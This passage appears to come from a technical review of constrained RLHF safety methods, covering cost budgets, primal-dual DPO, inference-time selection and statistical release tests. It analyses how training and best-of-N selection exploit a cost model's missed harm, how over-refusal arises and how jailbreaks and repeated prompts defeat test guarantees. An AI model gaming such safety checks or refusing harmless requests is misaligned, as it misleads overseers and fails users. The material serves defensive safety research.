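At β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, only a λ very close to 1.53 makes good use of the budget, and weights of 1 and 2 are both much too far off. In a real model, thousands of prompts with different critical weights smooth out the jump, but a coarse search can still miss the best value. This is probably part of why seven fixed weights did worse.

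The equivalence can also fail when training stops early. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small vision-language model for 80 steps with a 10% budget for harmful help. The multiplier peaked at 2 and settled at 1.42, and the model gave harmful help on 7.6% of held-out attack prompts. Fixing the multiplier at 2 gave a statistically indistinguishable 8.1%, while fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, no better than training without a budget. This was a single run, but it suggests that in short training the path of the multiplier matters as well as its final value.

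Neither finding shows that an adaptive multiplier can reach policies that no fixed weight can. The multiplier's benefit is that the developer can choose a budget and let training search for the weight.

### Learning directly from preference pairs

Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory because it needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids a separate reward model by taking the formula that gives the best policy for a reward and using it to work out the reward from the policy. Under this formula, a response has a high reward if the trained model makes it much more likely than the reference policy does. DPO can therefore adjust the language model directly until its probabilities fit the annotators' choices.

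A budget complicates this. DPO needs pairs ranked by r − λc, while annotators rank helpfulness and harm separately. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, describe several ways around the problem:

- **Constrained DPO** (Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains reward and cost models, uses them to rank the pairs again by r − λc, and then runs DPO. It still needs three models.
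- **SACPO** (2024) exploits a relation between the best policy for the reward alone and the best policy for r − λc. It needs two models but assumes that the developer already knows the best multiplier.
- **SafeDPO** (2025) swaps a pair's order when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, and then runs DPO. It needs only one model, but swapping pairs doesn't measure or limit the average cost.

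The method that Du and colleagues propose, primal-dual DPO, starts with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs, which gives a model π_r. By the formula above, the best policy for r − λc is proportional to π_r · exp(−λc/β). Rearranging this expresses the cost through the two models:

c(y) = (β/λ) · log(π_r(y) / π_λ(y)) + a constant for the prompt

The more harmful a response is, the more the final model must lower its probability compared with the helpful-only model. Training adjusts the final model until these reductions match the harm comparisons. The prompt-dependent constant cancels because both responses in a pair share a prompt.

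For the same reason, the pairs can't be used to check whether the average cost is within budget. In the full algorithm, people therefore vote on whether sampled responses are safe, and the algorithm converts their votes into costs. If 20% of the votes for a response are "unsafe", its cost is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. The algorithm then uses the average of these costs to adjust the multiplier.

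Du and colleagues prove limits on the lost reward and the excess true cost, assuming that human judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also assume that some policy is strictly within the budget, which is reasonable because a model could refuse every harmful request. But the data must cover the responses that the trained model might write, and the error terms grow with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs. That number is so large for a language model that the theorem gives no usable limit with realistic amounts of data.

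In practice, Du and colleagues skipped the repeated human votes. One version of primal-dual DPO uses a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it has no budget. The other adapts λ using the cost model from Safe RLHF. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the final Safe RLHF model scored better than both, but the scores came from Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models, which may have favoured it. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, both versions scored higher than every other method in the comparison.

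### A penalty that starts at the budget

Pandit and colleagues keep a fixed weight but apply it only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the budget:

maximise J(π) − λ · max(0, J_c(π) − d)

In the two-action problem without a KL penalty, the new penalty works at any weight above the critical value of 1.5, so the developer doesn't have to find an exact weight. With an ordinary penalty and λ = 2, the best policy always plays B and earns 4. With the new penalty at the same weight, it plays A a quarter of the time, uses exactly the budget and earns 5.5. It would do the same at λ = 10, because going below the budget brings no further benefit.

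The weight still has to be high enough, and retraining the reward model can raise the critical value. By the theorem, if no reward exceeds R in absolute value, a weight λ of at least R/ε keeps the excess cost of the best policy at or below ε. The proof assumes that the best policy within the budget has non-negative expected reward. Without that assumption, the same argument requires a weight of at least 2R/ε. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives a minimum weight of 100, although any weight above 1.5 would be enough.

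Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average and not for each response, although the paper's title uses the word "certifiable". The theorem also covers only an exact solution. In their experiments, a fixed weight of 30 moved every response into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful, which should not happen at the exact optimum. Noise is one possible cause. If a small batch goes over the budget by chance, the full penalty applies even when the true average is within the budget.

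They also train the cost model differently, on about 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. It gives each response a score from 0 to 1. If the scores match the true chances of harm, their average is the expected share of harmful responses, which makes a budget much easier to interpret. The table shows how each change affected human judgments of the results on the team's own prompts.

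| Cost model | Training objective | Safe responses | Safe and helpful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | New penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New model | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New model | New penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

On its own, the new cost model helped more than the new penalty. This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues, who got worse results from a plain classifier. But the two teams used different data, scores and test prompts, and the curated prompts may favour a cost model built from similar material. Neither result therefore shows whether comparisons help.

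### Choosing the weight without retraining

LARA, short for Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the budget when it selects a response. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe a procedure that amounts to this:

1. Sample several responses to each of a small set of prompts, and score them with a reward model and a cost model.
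2. For a candidate λ, weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β) and compute the weighted average cost.
3. Raise λ if this average is over the budget and lower it if it is under, until the two match.
4. For each new prompt, generate N responses and return the one with the highest r − λc.

The search is simple because the average cost of π_λ never rises as λ increases. The slope of the average cost is minus the average within-prompt variance of the cost, divided by β. Changing the budget requires a new search but no retraining.

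The guarantee is weaker than it appears, because picking the best of N responses differs from sampling from π_λ. With N = 1, for example, the system returns the original model's response regardless of λ. The theorem on estimating λ also needs enormous samples. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1 and a search up to λ = 2, one error term falls below 0.1 only after about 670 billion responses per prompt. In the experiments, however, the selected λ kept the measured cost within the budget for both base models, and lower values of λ let it go over.

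However, this budget applies only to the cost model's scores. The paper describes training that model with the standard comparison loss, which leaves its zero point arbitrary. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base model, separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project gave LARA the best trade-off among the methods that don't retrain the language model, though Safe RLHF itself did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, changing λ from 0 to 2 made hardly any difference.

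Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so GPT may have been rating overall quality both times. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if LARA had improved the cost model's scores without making the responses much safer.

### A second budget for refusals

With a single budget for harm, only the reward discourages refusal, so the model can meet the budget by refusing too much, like the robots in Safety Gym that stayed safe by barely moving. Han adds a second budget, so that harmful help on harmful prompts and refusals on harmless prompts must each stay below 10%. Each budget has its own multiplier, and the training data label which prompts are harmful.

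Han found that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, can cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, the penalised reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. Raising λ spreads the rewards further apart, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels this increase. In the experiments, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. Leaving out the division, or standardising the reward and the cost separately before weighting them, restored the multiplier's effect.

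After making this change and correcting a bias in the scorer, Han compared the method with standard GRPO across three training runs. Harmful help on held-out attacks fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, and the models refused at most 2% of 400 harmless queries. A system prompt that told the original model to decline harmful requests reduced harm almost as much, to 5.0%. But the prompted model refused 25% of a smaller set of 100 harmless queries, compared with 4% for the model trained with budgets.

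In the corrected runs, the multiplier on refusals stayed at or near zero because refusals never came close to their budget. The harm budget therefore didn't cause much over-refusal in this setting, where the ordinary reward already penalised refusing harmless requests. These runs didn't test whether the refusal budget would limit refusals under a stricter harm budget.

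## When the cost model is wrong

In Safe RLHF and the methods that followed it, the budget limits measured cost, which is what the cost model reports. Developers want to limit true cost, the harm itself. For a prompt x and a response y, the two differ by an error u:

true cost c*(x, y) = measured cost c(x, y) + error u(x, y)

The error is positive when the cost model misses harm and negative when it raises a false alarm. For a policy π that meets the budget d, averaging over its responses gives:

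E_π[c*] = E_π[c] + E_π[u] ≤ d + E_π[u]

Training controls only the part of the true cost that the cost model measures. The budget limits true cost only if the cost model's average error is also small on the responses that the trained model writes. Developers usually test a cost model on held-out responses from an earlier model, where the error can be quite different.

A cost model whose errors average zero on test data can become biased when a language model is trained against it. Suppose 1% of the test responses are missed harm, 1% are false alarms, and each error has size 1, so the two cancel. Training steers the language model away from everything the cost model flags, rightly or wrongly. The false alarms disappear but the missed harm stays, so the cost model now underestimates harm on average, even though it hasn't changed.

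If the error u were at most 0.02 for every possible response, true cost could never exceed d + 0.02, whatever the policy. But nobody can establish such a limit for a learned harm score, because a single harmful text that the model scores as harmless would break it.

### An example with 1% missed harm

In this invented example, every response is either harmless (true cost 0) or harmful (true cost 1). The cost model outputs 0 or 1 and labels 99% of the reference policy's responses correctly.

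| Kind of response | Share before training | Measured cost | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 0 | 81.8% |
| Harmful and flagged | 9% | 1 | 0% |
| Harmful and missed | 1% | 0 | 18.2% |

Training removes every flagged response. The reward model scores the missed responses 3β higher than the harmless ones, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), so the probability of a missed response grows by a factor of e³, about 20.1, relative to that of a harmless one. Missed responses then make up 20.1 / (90 + 20.1), or 18.2%, of the total. Measured harm falls from 9% to zero, while true harm rises from 10% to 18.2%.

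The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that all responses of one kind have the same reward. It also treats all prompts as a single prompt. Across real prompts, missed harm could grow only where the reference policy sometimes produces it.

The result depends heavily on the reward gap. The last column of the table converts the gap into the probability, predicted by the Bradley-Terry model with β = 0.1, that annotators find the missed response more helpful than a harmless one.

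| Reward gap | Growth relative to harmless responses | True harm after training | Chance of preferring the missed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3β | 0.05 | 0.06% | 43% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.1% | 50% |
| 1β | 2.7 | 2.9% | 52% |
| 2β | 7.4 | 7.6% | 55% |
| 3β | 20.1 | 18.2% | 57% |
| 5β | 148 | 62% | 62% |

True harm ends up above its original 10% once the reward gap exceeds about 2.3β. At β = 0.1, the reward model only has to score harmful compliance slightly higher for this to happen. A better cost model reduces true harm, but a somewhat larger gap can reverse the improvement. Cutting the missed share from 1% to 0.1% lowers true harm after training to 2.2%, and a further 2.3β of reward gap raises it back to about 18%. If the reward model scores missed harm lower than harmless text, training removes most of it even without the cost model.

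### Why the highest scores matter most

Real reward scores vary within each kind of response, which can greatly increase harm. Suppose half of the missed responses have no reward gap and the other half have a gap of 6β. The average gap is still 3β, but the missed responses now grow by a factor of 202 instead of 20, and true harm reaches 69%. The growth depends on the average of exp(r/β), which a few very high scores can dominate. Average error is a poor measure of this risk, because a cost model and a reward model can both be accurate on average and still make large errors on the same few responses.

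*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies the same effect when a system selects responses instead of training on them. The system draws N responses, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the paper's toy problem, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the other 60% are unsafe and rejected. Safe responses have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The learned reward adds random error to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

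The unsafe responses score much lower on average than the safe ones, but their best scores are higher. The system returned an unsafe response 2.3% of the time with N = 1 and 99.96% of the time with N = 8,192. Choosing at random among the responses that passed kept the rate near its starting level.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that if N, the number of responses drawn, is large enough, the system can become almost certain to choose an unsafe response, no matter how rare missed unsafe responses are or how small the average errors are. In the simplest case, every missed response outscores every safe one, so the system picks a missed response whenever it draws one. If 1% of responses are missed unsafe ones, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one.

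### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Researchers first studied this problem in reward models. They call it over-optimisation, meaning that training keeps raising the learned score after real quality has begun to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured it using a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so they did not have to collect human ratings at every step. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgements, optimised against a proxy, and checked the result with the gold model. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

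Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used a CMDP to address overoptimization in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and another whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other measures of text quality and diversity as a stand-in for human judgement. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose at first and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point.

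Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best combination of the two scores differed from the pair of proxy points they had identified separately, because the scores were correlated. It is therefore risky to find each score's proxy point alone and then train on both scores. Their constrained method keeps the language model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each score to reach its proxy point. In one version, the multipliers also push a score back down if it goes past its proxy point. They report that this improved their evaluation score, and that a search during a single training run can locate the proxy points.

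The search needs repeated access to the true objective or a good substitute, which a harm measure lacks. The experiments also used a small model, automatic evaluation and no measure of harm. In the missed-harm example, stopping measured cost from falling too low would only bring flagged responses back. Limiting the pursuit of reward would help more. Tripling β, for instance, makes the gap equal to the new β instead of three times the old one, and reduces true harm after training from 18.2% to 2.9%.

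### Errors in learned cost models

Pandit and colleagues directly compared two cost models with human verdicts. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with the Safe RLHF model and with their own, then scored every response with both projects' cost models. Human experts also judged the responses.

| Responses from | Cost model | Responses passed as safe | Harmful among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
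| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The Safe RLHF cost model flagged 906 of the Safe RLHF model's 1,000 responses, but the experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 safe. At least 628 of the flags were false alarms. Sensitive words seem to have triggered many of these. For example, the cost model flagged a reply that told the user to call a locksmith and another that refused to help with social engineering. Despite these false alarms, the responses it passed were hardly safer than those the other model passed.

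These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the team that built the competing cost model produced them on prompts from its own collection. Still, the Safe RLHF cost models had labelled about 85% or more of responses correctly on their own project's test data. The large drop on the other team's prompts shows that a cost model's accuracy on one test set can reveal little about its error on other data.

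Han measured how an error of this kind affects training. If the multiplier settles at a positive value below its upper limit, measured cost equals the budget, so true cost equals the budget plus the average error, d + E_π[u]. The scorer in these experiments, an open language model, estimated that the trained model refused 18% of harmless requests, while an independent judge put the figure at 2%. With a budget of 10% and an error of −16 points, the multiplier could settle in that range only if the true refusal rate were −6%, which is impossible.

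The refusal multiplier instead rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 and penalised refusals, although these were rare. The error in the refusal cost model therefore weakened the separate limit on harmful help. Harm on held-out attacks ended at 7.6%, compared with 4.8% after Han corrected the scores.

Han also distorted the probabilities from a better scorer without changing the order in which it ranked responses:

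- **Cubing them** turns 0.5 into 0.125. The scores then seemed to meet both budgets, the multipliers fell to zero, and harm was 12.2%, no lower than without a budget.
- **Raising them to the power 0.3** turns 0.1 into 0.5. Both multipliers climbed to their upper limit of 10, which then determined the result in place of the budget. Harm was 7.1%.

Tests of a cost model often measure only how well it ranks responses, so they would miss both faults. Averaging over a whole training run can also hide errors. The open scorer's average error on harm was 2 points over a full run, but its estimates were 24 points too low early in training. Han therefore fitted the correction to labelled responses from throughout a run. In a later run that Han checked in full, the corrected estimates stayed within 3 points of the labelled rates from step 20 onward.

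The labels for this correction came from another language model, used as a judge. When a person labelled 200 responses, the judge had caught only 72% of those the person marked harmful. Adjusting for the person's labels raised the estimated harm rate of one corrected model from 7.1% to 8.2%. The correction helped, but it made the budget depend on the judge's accuracy instead of the scorer's.

### Whether separate models catch each other's errors

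Suppose two safety checks each miss 10% of harmful responses. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they fail on the same cases. In general, if each check misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss:

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

The next table applies this to the missed-harm example, with a second check added and the reward gap still at 3β. Training removes every response that either check flags.

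| Correlation of misses | Share of harm that both miss | True harm after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 18.2% |

Each check alone catches 90% of harmful responses, but even with a correlation of 0.5, the true harm rate after training is higher than the 10% rate before it.

Models that learn from the same data are likely to make errors on the same cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that when one system both predicts the consequences of actions and scores them, shared data can make both parts fail together. In Safe RLHF, the reward and cost models learned from labels on the same pairs of responses. Annotators answered separate questions for the two models, but a kind of harm that never appeared in those pairs would still be new to both.

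Even an accurate reward model can also make the cost model's errors worse. Safe RLHF's annotators judged helpfulness separately from harm, so a reward model that learns their judgements correctly gives high scores to harmful compliance.

An experiment by Wachi and colleagues comes close to measuring this relation. They sampled 256 responses from a language model for each of 714 harmful test prompts and filtered them with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. They used another classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, as a stand-in for true harm. They then ranked the responses that passed the filter, using either Safe RLHF's own reward model or Skywork, a reward model from a different project.

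| Reward model | Harmful choices, N = 1 | Harmful choices, N = 256 | Cases at N = 256 where harm outscored a safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 9.1% | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

The responses, the filter and the harm labels were the same in both rows, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. The Safe RLHF reward model tended to give high scores to harmful responses that the filter had missed. Skywork gave them lower scores, probably because it learned overall preferences, in which harm counts against a response. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with another filter, harmful choices again became more common as N grew, but the increase was smaller.

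HarmBench's classifier also makes errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. The experiment shows how a reward model's scores relate to a filter's misses, but not how often two safety checks miss the same harm. To measure that, developers would need human labels on the trained model's responses that passed both checks.

### Cautious estimates

One remedy is to assume that a response is worse than it looks wherever the data leave room for doubt. An ensemble does this by training several cost models separately, then training the language model against their highest score, or against their average plus a margin that grows with their disagreement. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) applies similar caution to rewards. Its algorithm looks for the language model that performs best when an imagined opponent chooses the reward model. Applied to harm, this would mean using the highest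 cost that the data could plausibly support.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) concludes that ensembles help with learned rewards. They probably help with learned costs too, but only where the models disagree. If none of the models has learned to recognise a kind of harm, all of them will score it low, and their agreement will look like confidence. Taking the highest of the models' scores also adds false alarms. Three models that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless responses will together flag about 14% of them if their false alarms are independent.

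Another option is to limit how strongly selection or training can favour any group of responses. Let κ be the share of missed harm among the reference policy's responses that pass the filter. Let C be the average, over the final policy's responses, of how many times likelier they have become compared with the filtered reference policy. Wachi and colleagues prove that the final share of missed harm is at most:

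κ + √((C − 1) · κ(1 − κ))

In the missed-harm example, κ is 1/91, or 1.1%, and C is 3.7. The limit is 18.2%, equal to the share calculated earlier. Missed harm would be at most 8.5% if C were held to 1.5, and at most 4.4% if C were held to 1.1.

This limit connects test data to the trained policy. Before training, a developer can estimate κ by having people label responses from the reference policy that passed the filter, and then keep C small enough for the result to be acceptable. Keeping C small also reduces the improvement in reward. The limit never falls below κ, because staying close to the reference policy can't remove harm that the filter lets through.

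In the language-model experiment, a sampling method that limits C kept the rate of harmful choices closer to the starting rate when Safe RLHF's reward model did the ranking. With Skywork, 8.7% of the method's choices were harmful, compared with 6.8% when picking the top score. Limiting C weakened the ranking's effect whether it raised or lowered harm, and Skywork's ranking lowered it. Limiting C is therefore insurance for developers who don't know how their reward model scores harm that the cost model misses.

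### Retraining and red-teaming

Developers can also have people check samples of the trained model's responses, but the results must be used to correct the cost model. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a simple example of what happens otherwise. An agent chooses between a safe action and an unsafe one with a true cost of 1. The budget is zero, and the cost model assigns zero cost to both actions. If the multiplier responds to the true cost, it rises forever, but the penalty stays at zero because the multiplier is applied to the measured cost. The penalty therefore never favours the safe action, and the agent remains unsafe. In the missed-harm example, true harm would likewise stay at 18.2% however large the multiplier became.

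Retraining the cost model on new samples avoids this. Over-optimisation also makes the errors easier to find. In the example, people checking 1,000 responses would find about 10 cases of missed harm before the policy is trained and about 180 afterwards. If the retrained cost model caught nine tenths of these cases, a second run from the same reference policy would end with 2.2% true harm.

Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model over the three rounds of Safe RLHF. The first model correctly classified 95.6% of its test responses as safe or unsafe, and the later two classified 84.5% and 85.9% of theirs correctly. The test data changed each time, so accuracy probably fell because obvious cases had become rarer and the red-team prompts were harder, not because retraining made the model worse.

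Human annotators, as well as the cost model, found far fewer harmful responses after the third round. This is good evidence that the whole process reduced actual harm, but it doesn't show how much retraining and red-teaming each contributed.

Retraining only on the newest samples is also risky. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study models that check one of several requirements, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is in the required format. They measured how often a format checker ranked a fully successful answer above a failed one, where 50% is chance. As the language model improved, this score fell from 92% to 51%. A perfect format checker's score would have fallen almost as far, to 52%, because nearly all the remaining failures had the right format but a wrong answer.

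A developer who took this for a fault might retrain the checker on new samples with hardly any format errors. In a text-classification test, a checker trained on correct labels but with only eight examples of its target failure scored 54.5%, barely above chance. On another benchmark, retraining on the overall outcome made the checker worse at detecting failures missing from the new samples and led to more violations in every comparison. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented the damage.

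Once a language model has stopped writing crude threats, new samples contain none, and a cost model retrained only on those samples may no longer recognise such threats. A later round of training could then bring them back. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping harmful responses from every round in the training data and by testing the cost model against labels for harm rather than overall ratings.

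Red-teaming covers only the attacks that people think of, so new ones may still succeed. Pandit and colleagues tried 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent, on the Safe RLHF model. Their cost model rated 98 of the responses unsafe, compared with 14 from their own language model. They had trained that cost model on jailbreak data and used it to train their language model, so the comparison favours their method. Even so, the result suggests that the Safe RLHF model's low rate of harm on its own evaluation prompts did not carry over to these attacks.

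## Statistical safety tests and limits on rare failures

A model that met its budget on the training prompts may still exceed it on new ones. A statistical test on fresh prompts can show, with a stated level of confidence, whether the model stays within a limit. The result applies only to the quantity the test measures and the kinds of prompts the developer sampled.

### The Seldonian approach

A machine-learning algorithm usually searches for the solution with the best score on some objective. Users who want to rule out a certain behaviour have to change the objective or restrict the possible solutions, which takes expertise and often requires knowledge of the data that they don't have. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, shift this burden to the designer of the algorithm. The user supplies a measure g of bad behaviour,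 with values above zero being unacceptable, and a small probability δ. The designer must then provide an algorithm a which, given random data D, satisfies:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate on one part.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g.
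4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

The split is necessary because training adapts the candidate to its own data, so its results there look better than they would elsewhere.

Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. In a second experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. A standard algorithm often made dangerously low blood sugar more common, although its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never made it more common in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

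In both cases, the user could measure the unwanted outcome directly. The framework doesn't protect against behaviour that the user never thought to measure.

### A release test for language models

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method that Chittepu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this approach to the average score from a learned cost model. The test takes m prompts that the developer held back, samples a response to each and scores the responses. With c̄ as the average score and s as the standard deviation, the upper bound is:

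U = c̄ + t · s / √m

The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and the paper's 4,000 test prompts. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10, the test adds a margin of 0.20 to the average. With a limit of zero, a model with an average cost of −0.5 passes, while one with an average of −0.1 fails because its true average could plausibly be above zero.

To make a pass more likely, HC-RLHF trains the model against a pessimistic version of the limit τ:

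c̄ + K · s ≤ τ, where K = 4t_B / √B + 2t_m / √m

B is the batch size, and t_B and t_m are the t factors for B and m samples. With 128 responses in a batch, K is about 0.5. At a standard deviation of 10 and a limit of zero, the training target is therefore an average cost of −5 or less, much stricter than the −0.20 that the test requires. Chittepu and colleagues add the extra margin because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, which can make an unsafe version look safe.

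The theorem guarantees that a run of HC-RLHF has at most a probability δ of returning a model with an excessive average cost. With δ set to 10%, this doesn't guarantee that 90% of the models that pass are safe. If every candidate were unsafe, up to 10% would pass, and all of those would be unsafe. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A developer who tests ten unsafe candidates, each on fresh data, has up to a 65% chance of at least one pass. Setting δ to 1% for each attempt would reduce that chance to 10% or less.

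The test certifies the average measured cost on prompts from the tested distribution. A model can therefore pass even if it gives a few responses with very high cost or causes harm that the cost model does not detect.

### What the threshold means

Safe RLHF trains its cost model with safe and unsafe labels, which make a cost of zero the boundary between the two. HC-RLHF omits those labels and trains its cost model only on comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary. The user chooses the cost threshold τ, but the default of 0 comes from Safe RLHF, and HC-RLHF's plots treat responses with a cost above 0 as harmful. Adding a constant to every score could therefore turn a pass on the safety test into a failure.

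A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), also describes a cost model trained only on comparisons. The reference policy in that paper had an average cost of about 0. If HC-RLHF's cost models behave similarly, a limit of 0 roughly requires the new model to be no more harmful, on average, than the reference policy, which is much weaker than requiring its responses to be safe.

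A developer could make this comparison explicit by testing the difference between the two models' average costs on the same prompts. Any offset that both models' scores share on a prompt then cancels, even if it differs between prompts. Thomas and colleagues used this kind of relative limit in the diabetes experiment, which compared each new treatment with the original one.

The published algorithm for HC-RLHF has another problem when τ is not zero. It computes the bound from the raw costs and compares it with 0 instead of τ. With τ = −7, a model with an average cost of −1 could pass. Subtracting τ from every cost before the test would fix this.

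### Results on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. They measured safety with their own cost model and also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods' responses to 100 prompts.

| Base model | HC-RLHF responses with a cost of at most 0 | HC-RLHF less harmful | Tie | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
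| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 99% | 46% | 25% | 29% |

GPT-4o-mini also preferred HC-RLHF for helpfulness, by 57% to 29% on Qwen2.5-3B and by 55% to 30% on Llama 3.2-3B. The harmlessness results are less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, gaps at least as large as those observed would appear by chance about 10% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 6% for Llama. HC-RLHF also trained against a stricter limit, so Safe RLHF might have done as well if its limit had been lower.

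Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. Every model passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out set. This fits the theorem, but 30 runs without a failure establish only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject one.

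They then varied the limit on Llama 3.2-3B, with one run per setting. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. In all these runs, they used the cost model to check whether a model met the limit, so the results don't measure errors in the cost model itself.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve. This is usually a good approximation with 4,000 scores, but it can be poor when a very large cost occurs very rarely. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a cost of 100,000 and the rest have a cost of −1. The true average is about 9, but 67% of samples of 4,000 contain only responses with a cost of −1, and the model passes the test on those samples.

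Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but the developer must know the lowest and highest possible costs. In this example it would add a margin of about 1,700, so the model would correctly fail the test. If costs could only range from −20 to 20, the margin would be 0.68, compared with 0.20 for the t-test at a standard deviation of 10.

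Developers who worry about rare harm can count failures instead of averaging scores. If people judge the responses, this limits human-judged harm without relying on a cost model. Suppose a model fails independently with probability p on each test. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
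|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Passing all 3,000 tests is still compatible with about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. A model that fails 0.05% of the time has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Labelling three million responses at one minute each would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

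An automated judge would be cheaper, but its mistakes loosen the bound. If it catches only 72% of harmful responses, as Han's judge did, 3,000 tests without a flag give an upper bound of 0.14% instead of 0.1%. Even the looser bound assumes that the judge catches rare failures as often as ordinary ones.

### Users who choose their prompts

These bounds hold only if the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive after release. Users don't choose prompts at random, and some search for prompts that make the model fail.

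Suppose a model fails only on one unusual phrasing, which makes up 0.01% of test prompts. A test with 3,000 prompts misses it 74% of the time. If someone posts the phrasing online and it grows to 1% of traffic, the failure rate rises a hundredfold, although the model hasn't changed. A user can also repeat a prompt. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

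Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of prompts, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. They also warn that LARA, which sets its multiplier using a small sample, may be calibrated on prompts that differ from those in deployment.

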